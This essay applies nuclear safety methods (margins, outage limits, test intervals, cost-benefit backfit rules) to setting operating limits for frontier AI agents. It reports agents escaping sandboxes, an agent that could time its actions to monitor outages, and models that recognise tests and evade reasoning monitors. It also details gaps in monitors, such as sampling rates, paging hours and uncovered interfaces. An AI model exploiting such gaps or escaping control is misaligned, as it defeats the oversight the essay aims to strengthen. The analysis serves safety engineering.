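Regulators don't profit from a release, and they can hold every company in their jurisdiction to one standard. Koessler and colleagues consider them the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds. Anthropic's policy likewise favors having third parties decide which safety arguments are adequate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the law would also tie safety standards to a model's abilities and let the authorities stop models that fall short. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small",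 but doesn't say how small. Mowshowitz asks who would decide whether a risk assessment is good enough, and worries that companies could easily game the requirement.

The case for involving the public is that an engineer may be able to estimate a risk at 1 in 100,000, but engineering can't show that this is low enough for people who never agreed to it. The British limits are stricter for bystanders than for workers, and most people whom a misused AI system might harm are bystanders. In an older post, *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI said that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that it didn't know how to design a mechanism for this. The NRC's public consultation on its nuclear safety goals is a partial model. An elected legislature could choose the level of risk, a regulator could turn it into measurable criteria, and companies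 could then have to show that they meet them.

Legislators might set a far stricter risk limit than the companies would. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that American legislation has largely stalled but could move once Democrats take control of Congress in January.

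One country's limit may not be enough, however. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. If he is right, every American developer could meet a strict national limit while the total risk to Americans stayed well above that limit.

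## How evidence is turned into an operating limit

Once a company has an acceptance criterion, engineers have to turn it into limits that staff can follow, such as a maximum power level, a number of hours or a list of permitted connections.

### From a safety limit to a permitted range

In the pipe-break analysis, the fuel tubes must stay at or below 2,200 °F. Operators can't control that temperature directly, because the fuel would reach it only in an accident, but they can control the reactor's power. Higher power before a break means hotter fuel after it, so engineers can work backward from the temperature limit to a power limit, as in this example with invented numbers.

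1. They find the power at which the calculated temperature after the worst break just reaches 2,200 °F. Suppose this is 106% of the plant's rated power.
2. They subtract 3 points for errors in the calculation and 1 point for errors in the power meter. The reactor must shut down automatically if the meter shows 102%.
3. They subtract 2 more points because power drifts a little in normal operation, and nobody wants a shutdown every time it does. The operating limit is 100%.

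The three allowances add up to a safety margin of 6 points, which assumes that all three errors are at their largest and in the same direction at once. If engineers can show that the errors are random and independent, they can combine the allowances as √(3² + 1² + 2²) ≈ 3.7 points, and the limit rises to about 102%. Better evidence about the errors therefore allows the same reactor to run at higher power.

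A developer can derive some limits on an AI system by applying a safety margin to test results. Suppose a strong model tries to break out of a sandbox 20 times, and its fastest escape takes ten hours. The developer divides ten by five to allow for luck, better prompts and small updates to the model, and so requires its coding agent to stop after two hours and wait for a person.

This derivation is much weaker than the reactor's. The agent never escaped in under ten hours in 20 runs, but by the rule of three, it could still do so in up to 15% of runs. No physical theory supports dividing the ten hours by five. The limit also assumes that the agent starts afresh each session. If it can leave notes for itself, it can spread ten hours of work over five sessions, so the company must also wipe the sandbox whenever the agent stops.

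### How long a safeguard may be out of service

Probabilistic analysis is better suited to questions about time. Suppose a reactor's backup generator needs repair. The plant is less safe without it, but shutting down for every repair would be expensive, so the operator needs to know how long the plant may keep running.

American plants have fixed "completion times" for such repairs. NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2011), known as Regulatory Guide 1.177, covers the use of risk estimates to change them, and to change how often staff test equipment. The NRC updated it in 2021. The guide's measure of an outage is

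added risk = (risk rate with the system out − normal risk rate) × duration

For a reactor, the risk rate is usually the core damage frequency, which is how often per year an accident would damage the fuel. In an invented example, the normal rate is 2 in 100,000 a year, and it rises by 10 in 100,000 to 12 in 100,000 while the generator is out. If each repair may add at most a one-in-a-million chance of core damage, the outage can last 0.000001 ÷ 0.0001 = 0.01 years, or about three and a half days. The operator might round this down to three.

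The NRC uses a second risk rate, the large early release frequency, which is the rate of accidents in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate. Some equipment does little to prevent fuel damage but keeps the material inside the building, so its outages mainly affect this rate. The operator would calculate a duration from each rate and use the shorter one.

The formula also works for a monitor that watches the coding agent. Suppose serious harm happens 0.001 times a year with the monitor (once in a thousand years) and 0.05 times a year without it (once in twenty years). The company accepts an added risk of 0.0001 per outage. The longest permitted outage is then

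0.0001 ÷ (0.05 − 0.001) ≈ 0.00204 years ≈ 18 hours

Changing one assumption at a time gives very different limits:

| Assumption | Yearly harm with monitor | Yearly harm without | Accepted added risk | Permitted outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 18 hours |
| Unmonitored agent ten times as dangerous | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 1¾ hours |
| Unmonitored agent one fifth as dangerous | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 4 days |
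| Accepted risk ten times smaller | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.00001 | 1¾ hours |
| Twice as many agents running | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 9 hours |
| Agents may only read files during the outage | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 9 days |
| Monitor ten times worse | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 22 hours |

The rate of harm without the monitor matters most, but the company knows least about it because it can't leave the agent unwatched for years to measure it. If the true value could plausibly be 0.5, the cautious limit is under two hours. In this example, restricting the agent to reading files helps so much that the company might prefer it to an urgent repair.

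The last row allows a longer outage for a worse monitor because losing that monitor adds less risk. The formula measures only this added risk, so the company also needs a limit on the normal risk, which is ten times higher in that row. It needs a limit on total outage time too, because twelve outages of 18 hours would add 0.0012 a year, more than doubling the normal risk, even though each one is within its limit.

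The formula assumes that harm is equally likely at every moment of the outage. A broken generator doesn't make pipes more likely to burst, but an attacker, or the agent itself, might wait for the monitor to fail before acting. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that one of them would be ready to exploit any outage longer than a few minutes, the risk is a hundred times the accepted level, and shortening the outage from 18 hours to one wouldn't reduce it. A company that can't rule this out should halt the agent whenever monitoring is down, as the coding agent's operating limits already require.

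### Failures that nobody notices

The 18-hour limit starts when someone learns that the monitor is down. If the monitor fails silently, the outage goes unnoticed until the next test. The NRC's guidance pairs repair times with test frequencies because both affect the same risk.

Suppose the monitor fails silently once a year on average, at a random time, and the company tests it every 30 days. Each failure will then go unnoticed for about 15 days on average, which adds 0.049 × 15/365 ≈ 0.002 to the yearly risk. That is twenty times the risk the company accepted for a known outage. To reduce the average to 18 hours, the company must test every 36 hours. A simple script could do this by planting a fake attack each day and checking for an alert.

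The automatic stop that failed during OpenAI's September training run was probably already broken or misconfigured. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff had apparently taken the lack of an automatic stop as a sign that the alert might not be serious. A broken safeguard can therefore be worse than none if people take its failure to trigger as evidence that nothing is wrong.

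### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On September 29, 2026, nine days after that incident, OpenAI published guidelines for justifying a frontier training run before it starts. They cover reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. They don't cover internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express notes. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and these practices as early steps toward them.

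Several of the practices amount to operating limits on a training run. OpenAI recommends tracking whether models recognize when they are being tested, and setting thresholds that block further progress. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because a model that earns rewards for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide what it is doing. Staff should attack the sandbox with partly trained versions of the model, and attack every service the model could reach, including caches of internet content. They should store records of the agents' activity where nobody can alter them.

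IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior leaders should review the argument for each training run, and any one of them should be able to veto it. The run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Developers should also be able to trace where they used a model's output, such as to produce training data or grade other models. Otherwise, a misaligned model (one that doesn't act as its developers intend) would still influence later models after it was stopped.

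In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz calls the full version "a good aspirational list" but doubts that it would be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Like Collman and colleagues, he worries about listing known risks and treating the list as complete. He also wants an attempted violation to count as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it.

Counting escape attempts as well as successful escapes would improve the evidence for any limit. If a sandbox stops 99 of every 100 attempts, a company that counts only escapes records one event per hundred attempts. The number of attempts could double long before the company had recorded enough escapes to notice. Counting attempts would show the increase much sooner.

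The guidelines are easier to enforce than to justify. A developer can check whether a run paused when it should have. But to show that the time allowed for an alert is short enough, the developer would need to estimate how much harm the agent could do in that time and compare the estimate with an acceptable level of harm. OpenAI hasn't published such a level, so outsiders can't repeat the derivation.

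### Different limits at each stage

On November 18 OpenAI extended its account beyond training to the later stages of a model's life cycle. OpenAI uses different layers of protection at each stage and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next. The table combines OpenAI's description with details from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* and Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). "Alignment" here means training a model to act as its developers intend.

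| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI relies on most | Limits that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Sandboxed environments | Isolation and monitoring | No live internet in frontier training; restricted privileges; separate virtual machines |
| Internal deployment | More of the internet, Slack, company code and infrastructure | Alignment, system-level safeguards and real-time monitoring | Monitoring of all use with tools; no bypassing of security restrictions; no sensitive data to unauthorized destinations |
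| External deployment | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment and system-level safeguards | A monitor that can pause conversations, for models at the Critical level of hacking ability |

OpenAI bans live internet access during frontier training because it says alignment research, monitoring and the security of the internet's infrastructure are not yet good enough to allow it. This resembles a safety margin, because the less a developer can prove about a model, the tighter its limits have to be. But OpenAI gives no figure for how much better its evidence would have to get before it relaxed the ban.

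A small calculation shows how much evidence the move out of the sandbox can demand. Suppose the company accepts 0.01 leaks a year, and a leak requires an attempt, a gap in the sandbox and a failure to stop the attempt in time. During research, it assumes 100 attempts a year and a 10% chance that monitoring fails. If the failures are independent, the sandbox may let through at most 1 attempt in 1,000:

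100 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.01

Internal deployment removes the sandbox, so to stay at 0.01 leaks with the same monitoring, attempts must fall from 100 a year to 0.1. If the agent does 100,000 tasks a year, that is one attempt per million tasks, and by the rule of three the company would need about three million tasks without an attempt to demonstrate that rate. In practice, a developer would combine better monitoring, restrictions on tools and some evidence of good behavior. The example still shows why the safety case for the research stage can't justify the next stage.

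Evidence of good behavior in tests also has to apply to real work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a study of models that often reason about what a test is for. They respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which is surprising because a model that suspects a test might be expected to behave better. These models may have misjudged what the test was measuring. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. Such tests can therefore help compare two models, but a rate measured in them is not a good input to the calculation above.

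The limits on external use also have gaps. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's external monitor covers requests with tools through the company's Responses interface but not through its Chat Completions interface. The monitor can pause a conversation but doesn't routinely pass cases to OpenAI's human reviewers. A safety case that relies on this monitor holds only for the traffic the monitor covers.

### How quickly monitoring must lead to a stop

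OpenAI's internal monitoring works in four layers, with the cheapest one first:

1. Probes look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, at the cost of many false alarms.
2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs the case from the full history and can run code to check it.
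4. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI doesn't yet know how well the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior, so it also sends the second layer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag. This sample can reveal misbehavior that the probes repeatedly miss. If they miss the same behavior 60 times, there is about a 95% chance that at least one case is in the sample, though the reviewer model must still recognize it. A single dangerous act that the probes miss has only a 5% chance of being in the sample.

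In August OpenAI set time limits for responding to concerns. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. If the alert suggests a violation of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity rather than continue discussing it. The rules applied to training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and later to all use of Astra with tools.

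These are performance-based rules. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2024) contrasts such rules, which specify a measurable outcome, with prescriptive rules, which specify a method. So OpenAI can replace its probes with something better without changing the 30-minute limits.

Most of the published evidence that the limits are achievable comes from OpenAI itself:

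| Figure | What it describes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Extra computing for monitoring, relative to the model use that it covers | OpenAI's estimate |
| About 30 minutes | Time from the July agents' first escape to an alert from the new monitors | OpenAI's replay of recorded behavior |
| More than 30 hours | Time between that alert and the breach of Hugging Face | The same replay, compared with the real timeline |
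| 15 minutes, then 3 more | Time to flag the September breach, and for a person to start reviewing it | OpenAI's account of a real incident |
| 35 seconds | Longest delay between an instruction to stop a job and the end of its output | OpenAI's description of its new stopping system |

The replay addresses a serious gap, because OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running on the July evaluations. OpenAI says in The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* that the warning would have left time to intervene before the models reached external services. But Diario TI points out that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI also built the new monitors after studying the attack, so the replay is an easier test than an unfamiliar attack would be. Nor does the replay test how the monitors handle a model that changes its tactics when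 somebody investigates.

The September alert is stronger evidence, because the monitors caught an escape that nobody had staged. But it is only one case, and a reviewer would also need to know how many incidents the monitors missed to estimate a detection rate. OpenAI hasn't published detection rates. METR will assess the monitoring of the company's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

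In September, a person was looking at the alert about 18 minutes after the breach, but the run continued for more than two hours. Faster detection would have saved little time, so OpenAI's later work on a reliable stop addressed the right part of the problem.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that the company announced on November 9. Each research job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission to continue. Once someone cancels that permission, the job gets no more output from the model, even if its own code doesn't stop. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, adds that every research job involving agents must have an approved safety case. If Control Room fails, all requests are refused.

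In terms of the outage formula, OpenAI has set Control Room's permitted outage to zero. It may not have done so for the monitors, which could fail while Control Room keeps approving jobs. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has given no independent test results for the system and no count of the jobs the system has stopped.

The 35 seconds also begin only after a person or program decides to stop the job. As of late October, Diario TI reports, OpenAI was still working on an automatic pause for critical alerts that nobody dismisses within 30 minutes. False alarms had also led it to restrict when alerts could page staff. Alerts from frontier training could page someone at any hour, but those from other traffic could do so only during working hours, and OpenAI had turned paging off for internal use of Codex, its coding agent.

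These restrictions could matter more than the speed of the monitors. An alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday might wait until 9 a.m. on Monday. That is 63 hours, twice the warning the replay gave. The July escape happened during an evaluation, not a training run. If evaluations fall under the working-hours rule, the replay shows what the monitors can do, but not that anyone would respond in time. An automatic pause would fix this, but each false alarm would then stop real work.

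OpenAI's monitors run alongside the agent and don't approve each action in advance, so the agent can keep acting until someone stops it. The response time determines what else the company has to limit. Suppose an alert takes 15 minutes, a person needs 3 more to start and up to 30 to decide, and the stop takes less than a minute. The agent could then act for up to about 49 minutes before it is stopped. If the company wants to protect a 1,000-gigabyte file that is useless unless complete, it can cap outgoing traffic at 100 gigabytes an hour. Copying the file would then take ten hours, about twelve times as long as the response. A traffic cap can't protect a password, because a password fits in a single message, so the company has to keep real passwords away from the agent.

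### Keeping a limit valid

A limit may be wrong two months after it is derived because the model, its users or the attacks on it have changed. Buhl and colleagues left open when and how developers should update a safety case after deployment. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a partly automated way to do this. In most industries, people revise safety cases rarely and by hand, which is slow and expensive. A dynamic safety case connects the claims in the argument to measurements of the running system, so that a bad measurement shows which claims need review.

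The proposal borrows two methods used for self-driving cars. One is to write the argument in a form that a computer can check for consistency with the current system. The other is to attach safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim still holds. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrate the approach on a safety case template for hacking ability.

For the coding agent, with invented thresholds, the connections might look like this:

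| Claim in the safety case | Indicator | Trigger for revision |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can reach only the package store | Outgoing connections | Any other connection; the agent also stops at once |
| The monitor catches 98% of attempts | Fake attacks that staff plant | 6 or more misses in the last 100 |
| Staff decide on an alert within 30 minutes | Response times in drills | Any response over 30 minutes |
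| The agent meets about ten malicious files a year | Malicious files found | 16 or more in twelve months |
| The model is the one that the company tested | Version number | Any change |

Choosing a trigger means trading off false alarms against missed changes. If malicious files arrive at random ten times a year on average, the count will reach 16 by chance in about one year in twenty. If the true rate doubles to 20, the count will reach 16 in about 84% of years. A trigger of 12 would catch the change more reliably but would also go off in about three ordinary years out of ten. With either trigger, the count may take months to reach the threshold, so this indicator can't be the only protection against a surge of attacks.

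The trigger should also lead to a stricter limit, which the company chooses in advance and applies while it revises the case. OpenAI's monitors detected the September escape, as a dynamic safety case requires, but the run continued. Choosing the limit in advance matters because it is hard to agree on one while people are arguing about an alert.

OpenAI already has some triggers of this kind. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, under EU rules, the company reconsiders the safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must revise them sooner if further training changes a model's abilities or a new integration raises the risk. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misbehavior and uses that rate to help decide whether to continue or change the run.

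Unexpected failures can also serve as triggers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. Indicators chosen in advance might not have caught these failures, because the company hadn't known what to measure.

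Reviewing a safety case on a fixed schedule is too slow on its own. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about two months after GPT-6 Astra, well before a six-month review would have been due. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer model showed more signs of recognizing tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. Both changes weaken any evidence that a safety case carries over from the older model to the newer one.

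The outage example shows why the company should then recalculate more than one limit. The original risk was 0.001 a year with the monitor and 0.05 without it, so the monitor prevented 98% of the harm. If a new model evades the monitor more often and that share falls to 90%, the normal risk rises fivefold, to 0.005 a year. The permitted outage barely changes, from about 18 hours to 19½, so a company that reviewed only the outage limit would miss the increase in risk.

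Revision can also loosen a limit, as OpenAI proposes for its capability limits when safeguards improve. But the company finds that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Developers may therefore need a better monitor just to keep an existing limit, let alone loosen it.

Cârlan and colleagues don't try to establish whether the original argument was sound. If the company never considered that passwords could leak through the package store, it will have no indicator for such a leak, and every measurement can look normal while one is happening.

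## Whether a control may be adopted when deterministic analysis does not require it

Nuclear operators have had to decide for decades whether to adopt controls that deterministic analysis does not require. In both the United States and Britain, the law allows a reduction in risk to justify such a control, and sometimes requires the operator to adopt it.

### The American rule and the British duty

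The American rule on operating limits is in eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*. One kind of limit, a "limiting condition for operation", is the lowest level of performance from a piece of equipment that still allows safe operation. If the plant falls below it, the operator must shut the reactor down or take a remedial action that the license permits. The operator needs such a limit for anything that meets at least one of four criteria:

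1. Instruments that warn the control room of serious deterioration in the barrier around the reactor's coolant.
2. A variable, design feature or operating restriction that the analysis of a design-basis event takes as its starting point, such as the reactor's power in the pipe-break analysis.
3. Equipment that the plant mainly relies on to limit the harm from a design-basis event, such as the emergency cooling pumps.
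4. Equipment that operating experience or probabilistic analysis has shown to be significant to public health and safety.

Criteria 2 and 3 depend on deterministic analysis, but Criterion 4 does not. Suppose a plant has a small diesel pump that no design-basis analysis relies on, and a probabilistic study finds that losing the pump would triple the chance of core damage. If that increase counts as significant, the license must still limit how long the plant may run without the pump.

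The criterion sets no numerical threshold for "significant". It covers equipment, not measures such as a restriction on who may use the plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission may still add any further limit it finds appropriate. Operators whose licenses date from before August 18, 1995, need not propose changes to meet the criteria, and most American reactors are older than that.

The British duty is broader. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), a legal charity's summary of the leading case, explains that the Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of underground roads secure. An owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that securing them was not "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert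 it. The owner is excused only if the risk is insignificant compared with the sacrifice, so that there is a "gross disproportion" between them.

The ALARP test originated in *Edwards*, and it applies whether or not a control appears in any standard. The owner bears the burden of proving that a further control is not worth having. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) relies on the case in *ALARP "at a glance"*, though it also says that the courts have given little guidance on what the test means. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, not a prosecution, and that it came before the 1974 act that now governs workplace safety. These are fair objections to treating one sentence from 1949 as a formula, but they don't undermine the principle that an owner must consider controls that nobody has specifically ordered.

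### The argument, premise by premise

Neither rule binds an AI developer, so a developer or regulator who wants to use the same reasoning has to defend it. The argument goes like this:

1. The list of design-basis events is incomplete.
2. Probabilistic analysis finds a significant risk outside the list.
3. The control would reduce that risk.
4. The cost of the control is proportionate to the reduction.
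5. Therefore, the organization should adopt the control.

The list can omit serious accidents because accidents differ in more ways than size. Designers choose extreme events so that they also cover milder ones, and emergency cooling that copes with the largest broken pipe ought to cope with a small one. But at Three Mile Island a small leak combined with operator error, and at Fukushima in 2011 the plant lost electrical power for an extended period. Regulators who discover a gap should often extend the list, as they did when probabilistic findings led to the American rule on power loss. Writing a new fixed test takes years, however, and an organization can adopt the control in the meantime. A fixed test also suits a single severe event better than a risk made up of many combinations of modest failures.

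The claim that probabilistic analysis "finds" a risk is easier to dispute, since for AI systems the analysis often only gives reason to suspect one. But a rough estimate is enough if the control's benefits outweigh its drawbacks across the whole plausible range of risk. Operating experience can also support the estimate. Criterion 4 accepts such experience as an alternative to calculation, and people often find a near miss more persuasive than a calculated probability.

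A control can also fail to reduce the risk it targets. Suppose one engineer reviews the coding agent's changes and stops 80% of the harmful ones. The company adds a second reviewer, who stops half of what gets past the first, so the share getting through should fall from 20% to 10%. But if the first reviewer relaxes because a colleague will check again, and stops only 60%, the second reviewer lets through half of the remaining 40%. That is 20%, the same share as before the company started paying for a second review. The company should estimate the control's net effect, including how people will react, and then measure it, for instance by planting harmful changes and counting how many get through.

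People resist the cost premise for a different reason: a control's cost is certain, while its benefit is a small chance of avoiding something terrible. Some also object to weighing deaths against money. But an organization that refuses to compare them still adopts some controls and rejects others, and those choices imply a price for preventing a death that nobody has examined.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if an organization ought to adopt any control whose cost is proportionate. An operator could reasonably object that rules exist so that it can know when it has done enough. If passing every test is never enough, the operator can't plan, and a regulator can always ask for another control. British law largely overrides this objection, while American law gives it some weight, mainly by restricting what a regulator may impose on a plant it has already approved.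 The argument therefore readily shows that an organization *may* adopt the control, but more is needed to show that someone else may force it to.

### What a reduction in risk is worth

The yearly value of a control is

value = (chance of harm before − chance of harm after) × size of the harm

A control that cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000 reduces the expected harm by (0.001 − 0.0002) × $1 billion = $800,000 a year. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the company should adopt the control if it costs less than that.

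The British gross-disproportion test favors safety more than the ordinary test does. Analysts usually represent it by multiplying the benefit by a disproportion factor before comparing it with the cost. *Edwards* gives no number, but with an illustrative factor of three, the company must adopt the control unless it costs more than $2.4 million a year. A control costing $2 million a year would therefore pass the British test even though it fails the ordinary one.

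Now suppose that the estimate of the risk is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, while the control still removes 80% of it:

| Yearly chance of harm, before and after | Value of the control | Value with a factor of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100, then 1 in 500 | $8 million | $24 million |
| 1 in 1,000, then 1 in 5,000 | $800,000 | $2.4 million |
| 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 50,000 | $80,000 | $240,000 |

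With the factor of three, a control that costs $200,000 a year passes in every row, and one that costs $30 million fails in every row. Between $240,000 and $24 million, the decision depends on which row is right. A better risk estimate would change the decision only within this hundredfold range.

If the three rows are equally likely, the average value of the control is ($8 million + $0.8 million + $0.08 million) ÷ 3, or about $3 million. That is nearly four times the middle estimate, because the top row accounts for most of the total. An analyst who uses this average and then applies a disproportion factor may count the uncertainty twice. This happens if the factor is meant to allow for uncertainty, but not if it expresses a judgment that safety deserves more weight than money.

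Errors in estimating the control's effectiveness, by contrast, can lower its value more than they can raise it. In the original example, a control that removes 80% of the risk is worth $800,000, a perfect control would be worth $1 million, and a useless one would be worth nothing.

The value of a control also depends on which controls are already in place. Once the risk is down to 1 in 5,000, a second control that removes 80% of the remaining risk is worth (0.0002 − 0.00004) × $1 billion = $160,000 a year, a fifth of the value of the first. Either control might be worth buying alone at $500,000 a year, but not both. A company that assesses each control against the original risk will therefore buy too many.

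### A company's own choice and a regulator's order

A company doesn't usually need permission to adopt a control that deterministic analysis does not require, since passing a deterministic test means only that the company has met a minimum. It should still include the control in its safety case, so that staff don't mistake it for needless bureaucracy.

But a company weighs its own losses, which can be much smaller than the public's. Suppose the company in the $1 billion example is worth $100 million. It can lose no more than that, so the control is worth at most 0.0008 × $100 million = $80,000 a year to its owners. A control that costs $300,000 is a bad deal for them, even though it is a good one for everybody else. This is the main reason for letting regulators impose controls that companies would not choose.

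An order from a regulator needs more justification, because other people must pay to comply with it and it changes the terms of an approval they relied on. Such a change is a backfit under American nuclear law. The NRC's *Evaluation of Options*, a 2012 staff analysis, explains when the agency may require one.

- If the change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, the NRC must require it and may not consider the cost at all. The agency can also redefine what counts as adequate.
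- Otherwise, the change must pass two tests. It must bring a substantial increase in overall protection, and the increase must justify the cost. A change that only brings a plant back into line with existing rules is exempt.

The NRC's commissioners define "substantial" as "important or significant in a large amount, extent, or degree". They would not ordinarily expect the agency to impose an improvement with a small benefit, regardless of cost. So if a $5,000 change would prevent $10,000 of expected harm, the British duty requires it, but an American regulator probably could not. The commissioners added that the standard should not block worthwhile improvements, and they allow qualitative arguments, such as consistency with widespread practice or international standards.

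### Filtered vents after Fukushima

The longest argument about these tests concerned 31 American reactors of designs similar to those at Fukushima. Each has a containment, a strong structure meant to hold in radioactive material if the fuel melts. These containments, known as Mark I and Mark II, tend to fail under high pressure. An earlier study of one Mark I plant put the chance of containment failure at about 75% once the core was damaged. Operators can relieve the pressure through a vent, but venting after a meltdown releases radioactive material. A filter on the vent would catch most of it.

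At Fukushima, the operators could not get the vents to work properly, which made it harder to cool the fuel. In March 2012 the NRC ordered the 31 reactors to have reliable vents, mainly for use before the fuel is damaged. It treated that order as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not consider cost. The NRC staff then asked whether the vents should also withstand meltdown conditions, and whether they should have filters. The staff did not claim that adequate protection required either improvement, so both had to pass the backfit tests.

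The staff assumed that the relevant accidents happen twice in 100,000 years of reactor operation. Allowing for that frequency, a filtered vent would reduce the expected radiation dose to people within 50 miles by 8.2 rem a year, added up over everyone exposed. The guidelines valued each rem at $2,000. The average plant had 25 years left on its license, and at a discount rate of 3%, a benefit of one dollar a year for 25 years is worth about $17.60 today. The value to public health was therefore

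8.2 × $2,000 × 17.6 ≈ $290,000 per reactor

The staff estimated the other benefits in a similar way. The full comparison, in millions of dollars per reactor, was:

| | Stronger vents | Filtered vents |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Workers' health | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Property outside the site | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Property on the site | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Total benefit | 0.78 | 1.34 |
| Total cost | 2.03 | 16.13 |
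| Net result | −1.25 | −14.79 |
| Net result if accidents are ten times as frequent | +5.74 | −2.74 |

On the best estimate, neither improvement was worth its cost. The filter cost twelve times its benefit. Its benefit exceeded its cost, by $350,000, only if accidents were ten times as frequent and each rem was valued at $4,000, a figure the agency was considering. The harm from an accident was just as uncertain as the frequency. In one pessimistic simulation, economic losses were $33 billion, which would have made the filter's protection of property alone worth $11.6 million at the original frequency. But some people the staff consulted thought a filter would cost two or three times the $15 million assumed for installation.

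The staff recommended filters anyway, because of factors it could not put a dollar value on. A filter would give these plants, whose containments were likely to fail, a more independent layer of defense. Operators might also vent earlier and with more confidence if they knew the release would be clean. Other countries had already chosen filters. Slides from the NRC staff list 44 boiling-water reactors outside the United States, and show that 13 had working filters and 25 had commitments to install them.

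The operators' willingness to vent early deserved more weight than some of the other factors, because the table does not account for it. The staff also cited uncertainty about how often accidents happen, but the last row of the table already shows the effect of a tenfold error in that frequency. Counting this uncertainty again as a qualitative factor makes the case look stronger than it is.

Commissioner Kristine Svinicki argued that too many things must go wrong before a filter is useful. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *To Filter or Not to Filter, That is the Question* replied that the same failures must happen before anyone needs a vent, yet she and her colleagues had voted unanimously for vents. The reply isn't quite right, because operators can use a vent to help prevent a meltdown, whereas a filter helps only after one has begun, so more must go wrong before a filter is useful. The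 reply works better against anyone who would require vents built to survive a meltdown but dismiss filters because meltdowns are too unlikely.

In March 2013 the NRC announced that it would order vents able to withstand the heat, pressure and radiation from a damaged reactor, and would study filtering further with the aim of writing a rule. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the commission, had supported the staff's recommendation to order filters, according to Beyond Nuclear's *NRC commissioners vote down their staff recommendation*. Beyond Nuclear, a campaign group, accused the commission of protecting the industry's money at the expense of public safety. The commissioners were also uneasy about how much weight the qualitative factors were given. An NRC memorandum records that they had asked for a list of past cases in which such factors justified a change that the figures did not. They now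 told the staff to seek detailed guidance on using these factors.

A disproportion factor of three would have led to the same decisions. It raises the benefit of stronger vents from $0.78 million to $2.33 million, just above their cost, but raises the benefit of filters to only $4 million, a quarter of their cost. The commissioners did not use a disproportion factor, but their decision suggests that they were willing to pay somewhat more than the calculated benefit, though not twelve times as much.

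By June 2015 the staff had changed its mind. NRC's *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction* (2015) gives three reasons. First, a more detailed analysis found that a long power loss was less likely to damage the core than the staff had assumed. Second, testing the assumptions made the staff more confident in its figures. Third, pumping in water from outside could prevent many containment failures without a filter, and a filter would help less if the release bypassed it. This is the order effect from the previous example, since each control already in place reduced the benefit of adding a filter.

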